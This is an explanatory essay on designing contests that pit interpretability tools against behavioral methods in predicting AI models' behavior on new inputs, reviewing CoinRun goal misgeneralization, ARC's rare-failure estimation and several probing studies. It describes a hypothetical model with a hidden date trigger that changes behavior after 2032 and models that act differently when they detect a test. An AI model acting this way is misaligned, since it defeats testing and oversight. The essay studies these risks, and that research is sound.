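# Designing fair prediction contests between interpretability and behavioral methods

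## What a prediction contest between the two kinds of method is

A prediction contest compares two kinds of method for studying an AI system by using each to predict what the system will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. Interpretability methods use the system's internals, which include its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Behavioral methods use only the inputs the system received and the outputs it gave. Someone then runs the system in the new situations and scores both sets of predictions. Interpretability researchers often say that looking inside a system shows how it will act in untested conditions, and a contest is the most direct way to test that claim.

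### One game, two goals

In CoinRun, a simple platform video game, the player starts at the left edge of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a network towards behavior that earned reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random reachable places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

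"Get the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels equally well because both goals call for the same moves there. More footage of those levels would not have distinguished them, since the moves differ only when the coin is somewhere else. This failure is usually called goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skill but applies it to the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in a lemma that training an agent in an environment that leaves the goal ambiguous may produce goal misgeneralization, so the risk extends well beyond this one game.

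Small changes in training reverse the outcome. Agents behaved far better after Langosco and colleagues randomized the coin's position in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and reports that agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level found coins anywhere in a level. A forecaster who knows only that an agent plays CoinRun well therefore knows very little about what it will do when the coin moves.

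The case becomes a contest if contestants must predict, before anyone moves the coin, what one trained agent will do afterward. That agent is the *target model*, the AI system whose behavior the contestants must predict. Moving the coin is the *shift*, a change from the situations in which the model trained or in which researchers studied it. A *behavioral method* may use only the target model's inputs and outputs, so here it would work from recordings of play. An *interpretability method* would use the agent's weights or activations. The *forecaster* makes the prediction and may be a person, a program or another AI agent. Each side of the contest is an *arm*, defined by the tools and information its forecaster may use. For example, the forecaster in one arm might get recordings of a thousand training levels, while the forecaster in the other gets the same recordings plus the network itself.

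A forecast also needs to be compared with a simpler one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%, because coins often lay in its path. The agent's score alone is therefore weak evidence that it was interested in coins. In a prediction contest, the *baseline* is the forecast a method has to beat, such as one made from transcripts alone. If a method predicts 90% of a model's choices and "it will do what it did last time" also scores 90%, the method has not improved on that baseline. *Uplift* is how much a forecaster improves with a tool, compared with the same forecaster without it.

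The same agents show how the interpretability arm can make a wrong prediction. Their training involves two learned components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead and so steers the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues read the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, while the end of the level raised the estimate sharply. A forecaster with only those estimates would have correctly predicted that the agent would ignore a moved coin, but would also have predicted that it would stop at the end wall, where the estimate peaked. The researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through, and it kept going right all 114 times it reached that wall.

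### Tools for looking inside

A critic is easy to read because its output is a single number with a known meaning. Most parts of a network don't produce such a number, so an interpretability arm needs tools to read them.

A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the activations of an already trained network. They collect inputs with known labels (coin on screen, no coin on screen), record the activations, and fit the classifier to predict the labels from them. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a standard way to measure what a network has learned. However, a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the network may not use it.

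A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to reconstruct the target model's activations through a much wider layer in which only a few units may be active at once. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that researchers treat these units as a dictionary of concepts. The forecaster sees which units are active on a given input, usually with a short label for each.

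*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in", saves some of its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry the information about which landmark the prompt names.

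Each of these tools learns or tests something on a particular set of inputs, but the questions in a contest are about other inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt the experimenter chose. Lee and colleagues cite a sparse-autoencoder feature for refusing requests that was identified on chat-formatted text and did not carry over to ordinary web text. A shift in inputs can make the tool fail, as well as make the target model stop behaving well.

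Patching raises a further difficulty because it intervenes on the model, whereas a probe only reads it. A forecaster who can alter the model's internals and watch the output comes close to running the experiment whose result they are supposed to forecast. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a contest in which forecasters had to say whether a given edit to a prompt would change a language model's behavior. They barred patching and allowed only tools that read activations.

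### Why prediction is the test

Researchers test an explanation of a model's behavior by what it predicts because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, the true cause is usually unknown and the explanation can't be checked against it. In one of their cases, they asked Gemma-3-27B, a language model from Google, to explain a script containing a function that multiplies a random number by a value named "max", rounds down, and adds a value named "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, giving 2 to 9 in the example they show. Perhaps the names caused the error. This can't be read directly from the network, but if so, neutral names should fix the error. When the researchers renamed the two values "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

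Lee and colleagues go further and call prediction the strongest form of evaluation, because it puts a claim about mechanism to a test that the claim could fail. Interpretability research reached this demanding standard in stages.

The older idea was *simulatability*. The essay *how transparency changed over time* recounts that a model once counted as simulatable if a person could work through its computation in their head, as one can with a small decision tree. Nobody can do that with a network that takes images as input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) shifted the focus from the model to the person's performance. In its "forward simulation" task, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In its "counterfactual simulation" task, people see an input and the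 model's output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, turned that second exercise into a forecast. Participants saw an input, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicted the model's answer to an altered input. The study also supplied many of the controls that later contests depend on. Participants made predictions before seeing any explanations, which gave a baseline, and the explained examples were separate from the test cases. The test cases included enough of the model's mistakes that nobody could score well just by working out the right answer, which matters a great deal when the forecaster is a capable AI. With 32 students and more than 2,100 responses, only two of five explanation methods showed a clear benefit in any test. LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs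 around one input (and so is a behavioral method as defined above), raised accuracy on tables of data by about 11 percentage points. Explanations that compared the input with a similar known case raised accuracy on altered inputs by between 9 and 10 points.

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied the test to explanations that language models write about their own answers, and called it *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will infer that it would also say yes to penguins. Chen and colleagues measured *precision*, the share of such follow-up questions on which the reader's inference matches the model's actual answer, and *generality*, the variety of questions an explanation lets a reader answer. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, precision was about 80% on yes-or-no questions,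 where random guessing would get 50%.

Both studies found that explanations people liked were no better for prediction. In Hase and Bansal's tests, users' ratings of an explanation did not reflect how much it helped them, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and plausibility. This is a good reason to score forecasts rather than ask a panel which account of a model sounds more convincing.

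Chen and colleagues tested readers only with the explanation in hand. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) went back to testing the same people, and language models acting as judges, before and after. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the procedure down compactly. Let *x* be the original input, *y* the model's answer to it, *x′* the altered input, *e* the explanation and *P* the forecaster. The two forecasts are

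*P*(*x*, *y*, *x′*) and *P*(*x*, *y*, *e*, *x′*),

and the uplift from *e* is the accuracy of the forecast that includes it minus the accuracy of the one that does not. Put the output of a probe or a sparse autoencoder in the place of *e* and this becomes a test of an interpretability tool.

### What a contest can ask

People who call for a head-to-head contest may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

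Organizers may want to know which kind of method predicts better alone. In CoinRun, one forecaster would get only recordings of play and the other only the network. This is hard to arrange cleanly, because activations exist only when the network runs on some input, and whoever runs it will usually see what it does. Such a contest could also admit forecasters who use neither kind of evidence. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, predicted the choices of maze-running agents from their training history. They trained agents to seek one object, or two in succession, then placed them in mazes with 276 different pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. A mathematical model with only a few parameters predicted these preferences well, even for types of training sequence it had not been fitted to. Intuition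 would have been a poor substitute, because their agents tended to follow shape more than color, whereas a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line followed color over shape, preferring a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time.

A more practical contest tests whether an interpretability tool adds anything to what behavior already shows. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 copies of a small language model, each trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using its own hidden rule over ten fields of data. Every forecaster saw the same ten decisions and predicted 90 more, and some also got the output of one interpretability tool on those ten. When a model was trained to explain its rule truthfully, asking it worked at least as well as any tool. When it gave no explanation or a false one, tools based on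 gradients, which measure how strongly the output depends on each field, added 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Write *D* for the decisions the forecaster has seen, *V* for the model's own explanation, *W* for the tool's output, *X* for a new input and *Y* for the model's answer to it. If Acc\* is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the given information, then

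0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)).

The term *I* is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool reveals about the answer to someone who already has everything else. If it is 0.005 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the tool can add at most five percentage points. If it is zero, the tool adds nothing, however accurate it would be on its own, so a method could win the stand-alone contest and still provide no uplift. Uplift can't fall below zero for an ideal forecaster, but real forecasters can get worse with more information. Karvonen and colleagues saw tool outputs mislead their forecaster in some cases and help it in others.

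Finally, a contest can test which method finds a hidden objective, as in auditing games, where one team plants a goal in a model and other teams try to discover it. Discovering an objective and forecasting behavior are different skills. A four-field rule of the kind in *Pando* has 15 branching points, so an investigator could name all four fields correctly and still mispredict many individual decisions. Someone can also forecast well without knowing the objective. In CoinRun, "the agent will run to the end of the level" is a good forecast when the coin has been moved, even from someone who cannot say whether the agent is trying to reach the wall or just going right.

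There are three views on what such contests will or can show. The first is that studying a model's internals gives better forecasts on new inputs because, as Lee and colleagues stress, two models can behave identically while relying on very different mechanisms. The second is that behavioral methods forecast just as well when both sides get equal resources. Its supporters can point to Karvonen and colleagues, who found that none of the three tools they tried improved on the transcript alone. The third is that contests with known answers test the wrong thing, since anyone who can check a forecast by running the model did not need the forecast, and interpretability matters most where no such check exists.

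## The case that a model's internals predict its behavior on new inputs better

The most ambitious argument for this view comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works mostly on the theory of keeping AI systems aligned with their developers' intentions. ARC hopes to use a model's weights to estimate how often the model would behave in rare, dangerous ways that testing would miss. Two academic groups have run experiments in which internals predicted behavior on new inputs, one with hundreds of tiny networks and the other with a standard language model.

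### Why testing might miss a failure

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton 2025), a talk on ARC's work, describes an imaginary model that infers the current year from every input. It behaves as its developers want before 2032 and completely differently from then on. To see the change, a tester who has only inputs and outputs must produce an input from which the model infers that 2032 has arrived. Changing the dates on some newspaper articles probably won't work, because a capable model will detect that other details don't fit and infer that this is a test. Some triggers would be impossible for anyone to find efficiently. For example, a hash function is quick to compute but hard to run backwards, so a model's behavior could change only on inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. Someone who reads the imaginary model's internals might find the branch that checks the year, without needing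 an input that triggers the change.

Sampling also takes too many runs to find very rare failures. A tester limited to a billion runs may well never see a failure whose probability is below one in a billion. That failure still matters because a shift in the inputs can make it common, as the arrival of 2032 would in this example.

Hilton proposes making the tester's job easier. The tester doesn't know which details would make an article from 2032 convincing, so they randomize the president's name and everything else they are unsure of, until some articles in the distribution would probably pass. An algorithm then works out from the model's internals how often the trigger would fire across that distribution. It might find three neurons that each detect one detail and determine that the bad behavior follows if all three fire, even though nobody has an input that makes all three fire.

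### Estimating without sampling

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* puts numbers on a similar case. Suppose an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, and the structure of the model shows that they are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need roughly 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this. Someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

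The reduction in runs depends entirely on the three conditions being independent, which would be very hard to establish from outputs alone. If a shared cause made all three coincide once in 10¹⁰ inputs, three million runs would almost certainly not reveal it, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of 100 million. This is the clearest reason to expect internals to provide information that more testing can't.

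ARC generalizes the idea in a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. Let *M* be a network with parameters *θ* that takes two inputs, a context *c* and a random input *x*. Write *μ*(*c*) for its average output over *x*, and *σ*²(*c*) for the variance of that output. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator *G*, and every *θ* has an explanation *π* at most about as long as *θ* itself, such that for any tolerance *ε*:

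- *G* takes no longer than about 1/*ε*² runs of *M*;
- the average over *c* of (*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − *μ*(*c*))² is at most *ε*² times the average of *σ*²(*c*);
- *G* is "mechanistic".

The limits on time and error are those of random sampling. Averaging 10,000 runs, for example, corresponds to *ε* = 0.01 and gives an expected squared error of one ten-thousandth of the variance. *G* must do well across many contexts, which stops *π* from simply containing the answer. The explanation may be as large and as opaque to people as the network, provided that an algorithm can use it.

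"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, its known structure suggests an average output of zero, and 100 trial inputs all return 1. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would keep the estimate of zero for the other million or so inputs, so its answer would be 100 divided by 2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects that a short explanation exists, and the estimator may answer 1 once it has that explanation. This caution is meant for models like the one whose behavior changes in 2032, where observed behavior is a poor guide to the rest.

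ARC asks only that an estimator do at least as well as sampling, because some computations contain randomness that no explanation can describe more briefly. It hopes that an estimator that meets this standard will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

The principle is only that an explanation exists. ARC has a stronger, more useful version, in which a second algorithm follows the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in about the same time as the training takes. The reason for following the training, according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, is that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its input-output behavior, and in the worst case a network's weights could be like that. An interpretability arm that receives only the finished weights therefore has a harder task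 than ARC has set itself, so a contest meant to test ARC's claim should supply the training record too.

### What ARC has shown so far

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its main success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered networks, with random weights. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates how each layer transforms it, without running the network on any input. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it is faster than sampling at the same accuracy by a factor equal to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because ARC had not optimized the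 code for hardware. For rare events, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, using about as much computation as *N* samples would take.

This algorithm can't yet follow the structure that training creates, and the earlier evidence on trained networks is less favorable. Hilton reports tests on language models of one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a randomly chosen word-piece, such as "tree", as the most likely next one. The true probabilities lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. ARC's best internals-based method beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which tries inputs that are more likely to cause the event and then corrects for that bias. Hilton counts importance sampling as a black-box method but concedes that the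 line is blurry. These versions chose their inputs using gradients, which require the weights, so a strictly behavioral arm could not have used them.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's returning executive director, describes the program as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, which Christiano puts at less than even odds. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Christiano also acknowledges that one still has to run GPT-5.6 to learn how often it solves a certain type of math problem.

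ARC had also hoped to prove that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than random sampling, so that its squared errors add up to a finite total. The squared error of random sampling falls in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, a note of 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report finding such estimators for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. Then an internal OpenAI model, working in a collaboration between the two organizations, found a counterexample to the conjecture, which ARC verified in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the counterexample, each input follows a long chain of random lookup tables, partly shared with other inputs, and the output depends on where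 the chain ends. This disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how many times an estimator consults the data. The main version, which counts computing time, is very likely false as well, though disproving it may require an extra assumption from complexity theory.

The result does not refute the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues say it lowers their confidence in the principle only slightly. But ARC has no definition of "mechanistic," and the result removed a possible substitute for one. If mechanistic estimators always strictly beat random sampling, researchers could have told AI systems to search for anything that did so, without defining the term. The substitute would still have been imperfect, because some sampling schemes with cleverly spaced samples also beat random sampling but are not mechanistic.

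So far, ARC has offered a reason to expect methods that use internals to estimate rare failures better than behavioral methods do, and a demonstration on untrained networks. It also compares against random sampling, but a good behavioral forecaster would do more than sample at random.

### Networks that agree in training and differ outside it

Li, Wattenberg and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to judge whether a string of up to 40 parentheses was valid. As in CoinRun, the training data fitted two rules equally well. The *equal-count* rule requires as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The *nested* rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string passed both rules or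 failed both. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 strings that, like ")(", pass only the equal-count rule.

The models had one to three layers and differed in a few training settings and in their random starting points. All reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On the test strings, 66 models accepted everything, as the equal-count rule requires, and 28 rejected at least 90%, which is close to what the nested rule requires. Many fell in between. Another 18, all with a single layer, judged each test string by its first symbol, a rule that the researchers had not planned for and that these models did not follow on ordinary strings.

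Li and colleagues looked at a model's *attention heads* to predict which rule it would follow. A head gathers information from earlier positions in the input, giving each a weight. At the end of the string, where the model produces its answer, some heads weighted each position according to whether closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones up to that position. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position. They predicted that any model with a head that was hierarchical on ordinary strings would follow the nested rule on the test strings.

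Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

Li and colleagues also scored predictions on held-out models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen nested-rule model above a randomly chosen other model. Guessing scores 0.5. They compared predictions based on the heads with predictions from the training settings alone (depth, number of heads, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights) and with those of a classifier trained on simple statistics of attention.

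| Forecast based on | Held-out models, familiar settings | Held-out models, new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the held-out models had familiar settings, the recipe predicted the rule better than the models' internals did. The internals were the better predictor only when the combination of depth and weight decay was new, in which case the recipe did little better than chance.

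The researchers repeated the exercise with 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become a question by moving "does" to the front, but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb will move "doesn't". The training sentences fit both rules. The presence of a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted the correct rule with 76% precision and 85% recall (the share of correct-rule models that had the head). Since 59 of the 79 models had such a head, about 53 must have followed the correct rule. Predicting the correct rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for predictions based on the head. The head's AUC of 0.76 shows that it is informative, but the gain in accuracy is small.

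Li and colleagues then tested whether the heads in the parenthesis models cause the behavior they predict. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions, which erases any attention pattern, and ran the test strings again. Models with heads that always favored the positions where nesting was broken now followed the nested rule less closely, as one would expect if they had been using the pattern. Other models had "sign-matching" heads, which favor broken positions only if the string also ends in a broken state. Those models followed the nested rule more closely once the pattern was erased, so the sign-matching heads had been making them follow the rule less closely, even though the heads predicted that the models would follow it.

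A network that learns to track nesting may develop several patterns that reflect nesting, and some may not contribute to its answer. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either by-products of learning the nested rule or parts that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In either case, the heads indicate which rule the network has learned, even if they play no part in applying it. In a prediction contest, this kind of evidence counts as much as a causal account. However, a by-product found in one group of models may be absent in another, and the fall from 0.85 to 0.73 under new settings gives some idea of how much this can weaken predictions.

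Causal tests on familiar inputs would not have been more reliable. Erasing the patterns lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effects on the test strings.

The experiment included no behavioral forecaster, which is a large gap if it is treated as a contest. Records of right and wrong answers on ordinary strings would have helped such a forecaster little, because the models hardly differed there, but the models' output probabilities might have helped. A behavioral forecaster that could choose its own inputs would have won almost immediately by trying a few strings like ")(". The result is therefore relevant to cases where the forecaster can't construct the revealing input, which is also the situation that worries ARC.

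Li and colleagues also did not describe any forecasts recorded before the outcomes were known. The same group had already reported in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (Kaufmann, Li and colleagues, 2024) that observing the internals could predict behavior on this parenthesis task, so the held-out test measured the strength of a link they had already found. They also knew how the strings would change in the test. Without that knowledge, they would have had much less reason to look for a hierarchical head, which tracks exactly the property that separates the two rules on the test strings.

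### Checking whether the usual mechanism is running

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked with a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and asked when its answers would be wrong. They used five tasks:

- name the person in a short story whose name appears only once;
- say whether a price lies between two bounds;
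- give the country of a city;
- answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge;
- obey an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from.

One approach starts from an account of how the model solves a task when it succeeds. Given "Anna and Ben were working at the shop. Ben decided to give a book to", the model seems to compute whether the name that isn't repeated (Anna) came first or second, and then to copy the name from that position. A search procedure finds the part of the activations that represents that position.

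*Counterfactual simulation* then checks whether that part plays the same role on a new input. The researchers copy its activations from the run on Anna and Ben into runs on other stories that the model is known to answer correctly. If the activations encode "first", the model should now answer with the first name in each of those stories. The more often it does, the more likely the method rates the original answer to be correct. *Value probing* takes less computation. A probe reads "first" or "second" from the same activations, and the method treats an uncertain reading as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

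The baselines were the model's *confidence*, meaning the probability it assigned to its own output, and ordinary probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence is a behavioral method if the forecaster can see output probabilities. The table gives the AUC on familiar prompts and then on one type of altered prompt. Half the answers in each test set were wrong. For confidence, the table shows the best of the four versions Huang and colleagues tried.

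| Task and alteration | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Confidence | Probe on last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepeated name; Chinese names | 0.999 → 0.997 | 0.804 → 0.611 | 0.935 → 0.767 | 0.822 → 0.607 |
| Price range; new currency symbol | 0.907 → 0.856 | 0.888 → 0.777 | 0.804 → 0.631 | 0.955 → 0.627 |
| City's country; Japanese template | 0.908 → 0.939 | 0.603 → 0.691 | 0.836 → 0.908 | 0.895 → 0.808 |
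| MMLU; distracting extra option | 0.785 → 0.810 | 0.798 → 0.774 | 0.810 → 0.770 | 0.804 → 0.694 |
| Harry Potter; reworded request | 0.919 → 0.772 | 0.774 → 0.649 | 0.682 → 0.739 | 0.940 → 0.648 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of the ten alterations (two per task) and raised the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was usually weaker. The ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on familiar prompts in three of the five tasks but fell behind it in all five once the prompts changed, so choosing a method by its score on familiar prompts would often have led to the wrong choice.

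Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence also grew with the size of the shift. In the city task, Huang and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, both with cities from the same country. With Vietnamese cities, the model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and counterfactual simulation and confidence both scored about 0.93. With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%. Counterfactual simulation still scored 0.931, while the best version of confidence dropped to 0.739. This is the study's best evidence that internals matter most when conditions change.

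Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model actually uses can reliably signal its behavior. The apparent contradiction with the sign-matching heads arises because the two studies compare different things. Huang and colleagues follow one model across many inputs and check whether its usual mechanism is still running, so a feature outside that mechanism helps little in predicting behavior. Li and colleagues compare many models, and a by-product can reveal which mechanism a model acquired.

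The researchers protected their forecasts better than Li and colleagues did, by tuning each method on familiar prompts and then applying it to the altered ones. However, they describe no forecasts registered in advance, and they chose the alterations themselves, looking for changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy but left the correct way of solving the task intact. Such changes suit a method that checks for a known way of solving the task. A shift that required a different solution would have been a harder test, and so would a task whose mechanism nobody had worked out. MMLU comes closest to such a task, because its questions share little besides their format, and the gain over confidence there was only 0.04.

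The behavioral side was also weaker than it could have been. Confidence depends heavily on which output tokens the forecaster counts. On longer Harry Potter passages, the first few tokens gave an AUC of 0.626 and the answer itself gave 0.931, but on reworded requests the first tokens did better, at 0.739 against 0.491 for the answer. Counterfactual simulation also takes more compute, because it reruns the model once for every comparison story.

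The larger problem is that counterfactual simulation starts with the model's answer on the new input and estimates whether that answer is right. This is closer to grading an answer than to predicting one, and a behavioral method could do it too. Anyone who reads the story about Anna and Ben can see that the answer should be Anna, and checking whether a price lies between two bounds takes simple arithmetic. Huang and colleagues did not include a forecaster, human or AI, that read only the prompt and the answer.

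## The case that behavioral methods predict as well when given equal resources

One argument for behavioral methods is that complex systems allow no shortcuts, so the way to learn what a model will do is to run it. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, takes this idea from ecology, where a system is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its future state without going through the steps in between. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead, but ecologists have no comparable way to work out what an invasive species will do. Park expects advanced AI systems to be more like ecosystems. If researchers can fully specify an agent's environment, the most efficient way to predict its behavior would be to run it in an exact copy, which would be faster than studying its internals. If they can't, Park recommends simple models built on sound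 principles, such as game theory, and accepts that these will predict only a few broad things.

In most replies to the essay, commenters accept that nobody will predict an advanced system's every action, but deny that this makes studying its internals useless. One points out that nobody can predict the moves of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Details found inside a model might likewise support a broad prediction, for example that it behaves differently when it detects a test. ARC's estimates of how often a model fails are broad in the same sense. Another commenter objects that the same argument would rule out predicting people, who are also complex, yet we predict them fairly well from their goals and habits. A third thinks predictability comes in degrees, since chemistry's models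 carry over to new conditions much better than ecology's, and that it is hard to know in advance which the study of networks will resemble. Another worry is that running a dangerous model to see what it does may cause the harm people wanted to predict. Park agreed that broad predictions are possible but doubted that interpretability researchers would find them quickly enough.

In a prediction contest, neither arm may run the target model on the test cases, so both need a shortcut. Irreducibility would therefore hurt a forecaster who reads transcripts as much as one who reads activations. Experiments have to settle Park's remaining claim, that a forecaster learns more from watching a model behave than from spending the same effort on its internals.

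### An early test with GPT-4 as the forecaster

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations of two small language models helped GPT-4 predict their answers. It used yes-or-no questions without a correct answer, on topics such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas, so that GPT-4 could not score well just by knowing the subject. Each question came from a template with five blanks, and the test questions included phrases that had never filled those blanks in the training questions. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions and the target model's probability of answering yes to each. In the explanation arms, it also saw an explanation of each of those ten answers, but never one for the test question, which might have given the answer away.

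Two of the four kinds of explanation used the model's internals. One listed the words that received the most attention in the model, and the other listed the words that most affected the answer, according to the network's gradients. The two behavioral kinds were a similar question that got a clearly different answer and the target model's own written reasoning.

Mills and colleagues scored the forecasts by *KL divergence*, which is zero when the forecast probability equals the model's. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 60% for a true 80% scores about 0.09. GPT-4 without explanations averaged 0.10 on one target model and 0.08 on the other. With explanations, it averaged 0.09 to 0.10 on the first and 0.08 to 0.10 on the second, so none of the four types of explanation reliably helped. A simple statistical model fitted to the text of the questions came close to GPT-4, at 0.11 and 0.09.

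To test whether GPT-4 could use explanations at all, the researchers also had it predict an artificial target that computed a weighted sum of the five phrases. A vague but true description of that target cut the divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the actual weights cut it to 0.16. Ten people who each spent 40 hours on the task got no clear overall benefit from the explanations either, and they mostly predicted worse than GPT-4.

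*ALMANACS* is now mostly of historical interest, because its target models were weak even when it was published and its explanation methods predate the tools interpretability researchers currently favor. But its control condition, the same forecaster without the explanation, is still the right one.

### How CHIVE turns odd behavior into questions

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison in August 2026 with newer tools and much stronger forecasters. Their questions came from CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that searches for surprising behavior in ordinary use, then experiments on the prompt to find out what causes it.

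The target model answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for checking whether a single response shows the behavior, and this question stays fixed. The investigator then tries roughly 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target model gives 30 new responses, and a separate model counts how many show the behavior. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers keep only investigations that score at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigator model.

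The investigator tested several explanations for the model's error on the random-number function with the misleading names "max" and "min". When the function stood alone, the model still misstated the range in about 93% of responses, which ruled out the surrounding script as the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", the model made the error 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what the two values did lowered the error rate only from 87% to 73%.

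The investigator's explanations may be partly wrong, so the researchers scored forecasters only on measured outcomes. Each question is a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between makes sampling noise less likely to determine the answer. False claims are still plausible because each describes an edit the investigator thought worth trying.

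The researchers then removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose result did not reproduce, or whose edit changed more than one thing. This left 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

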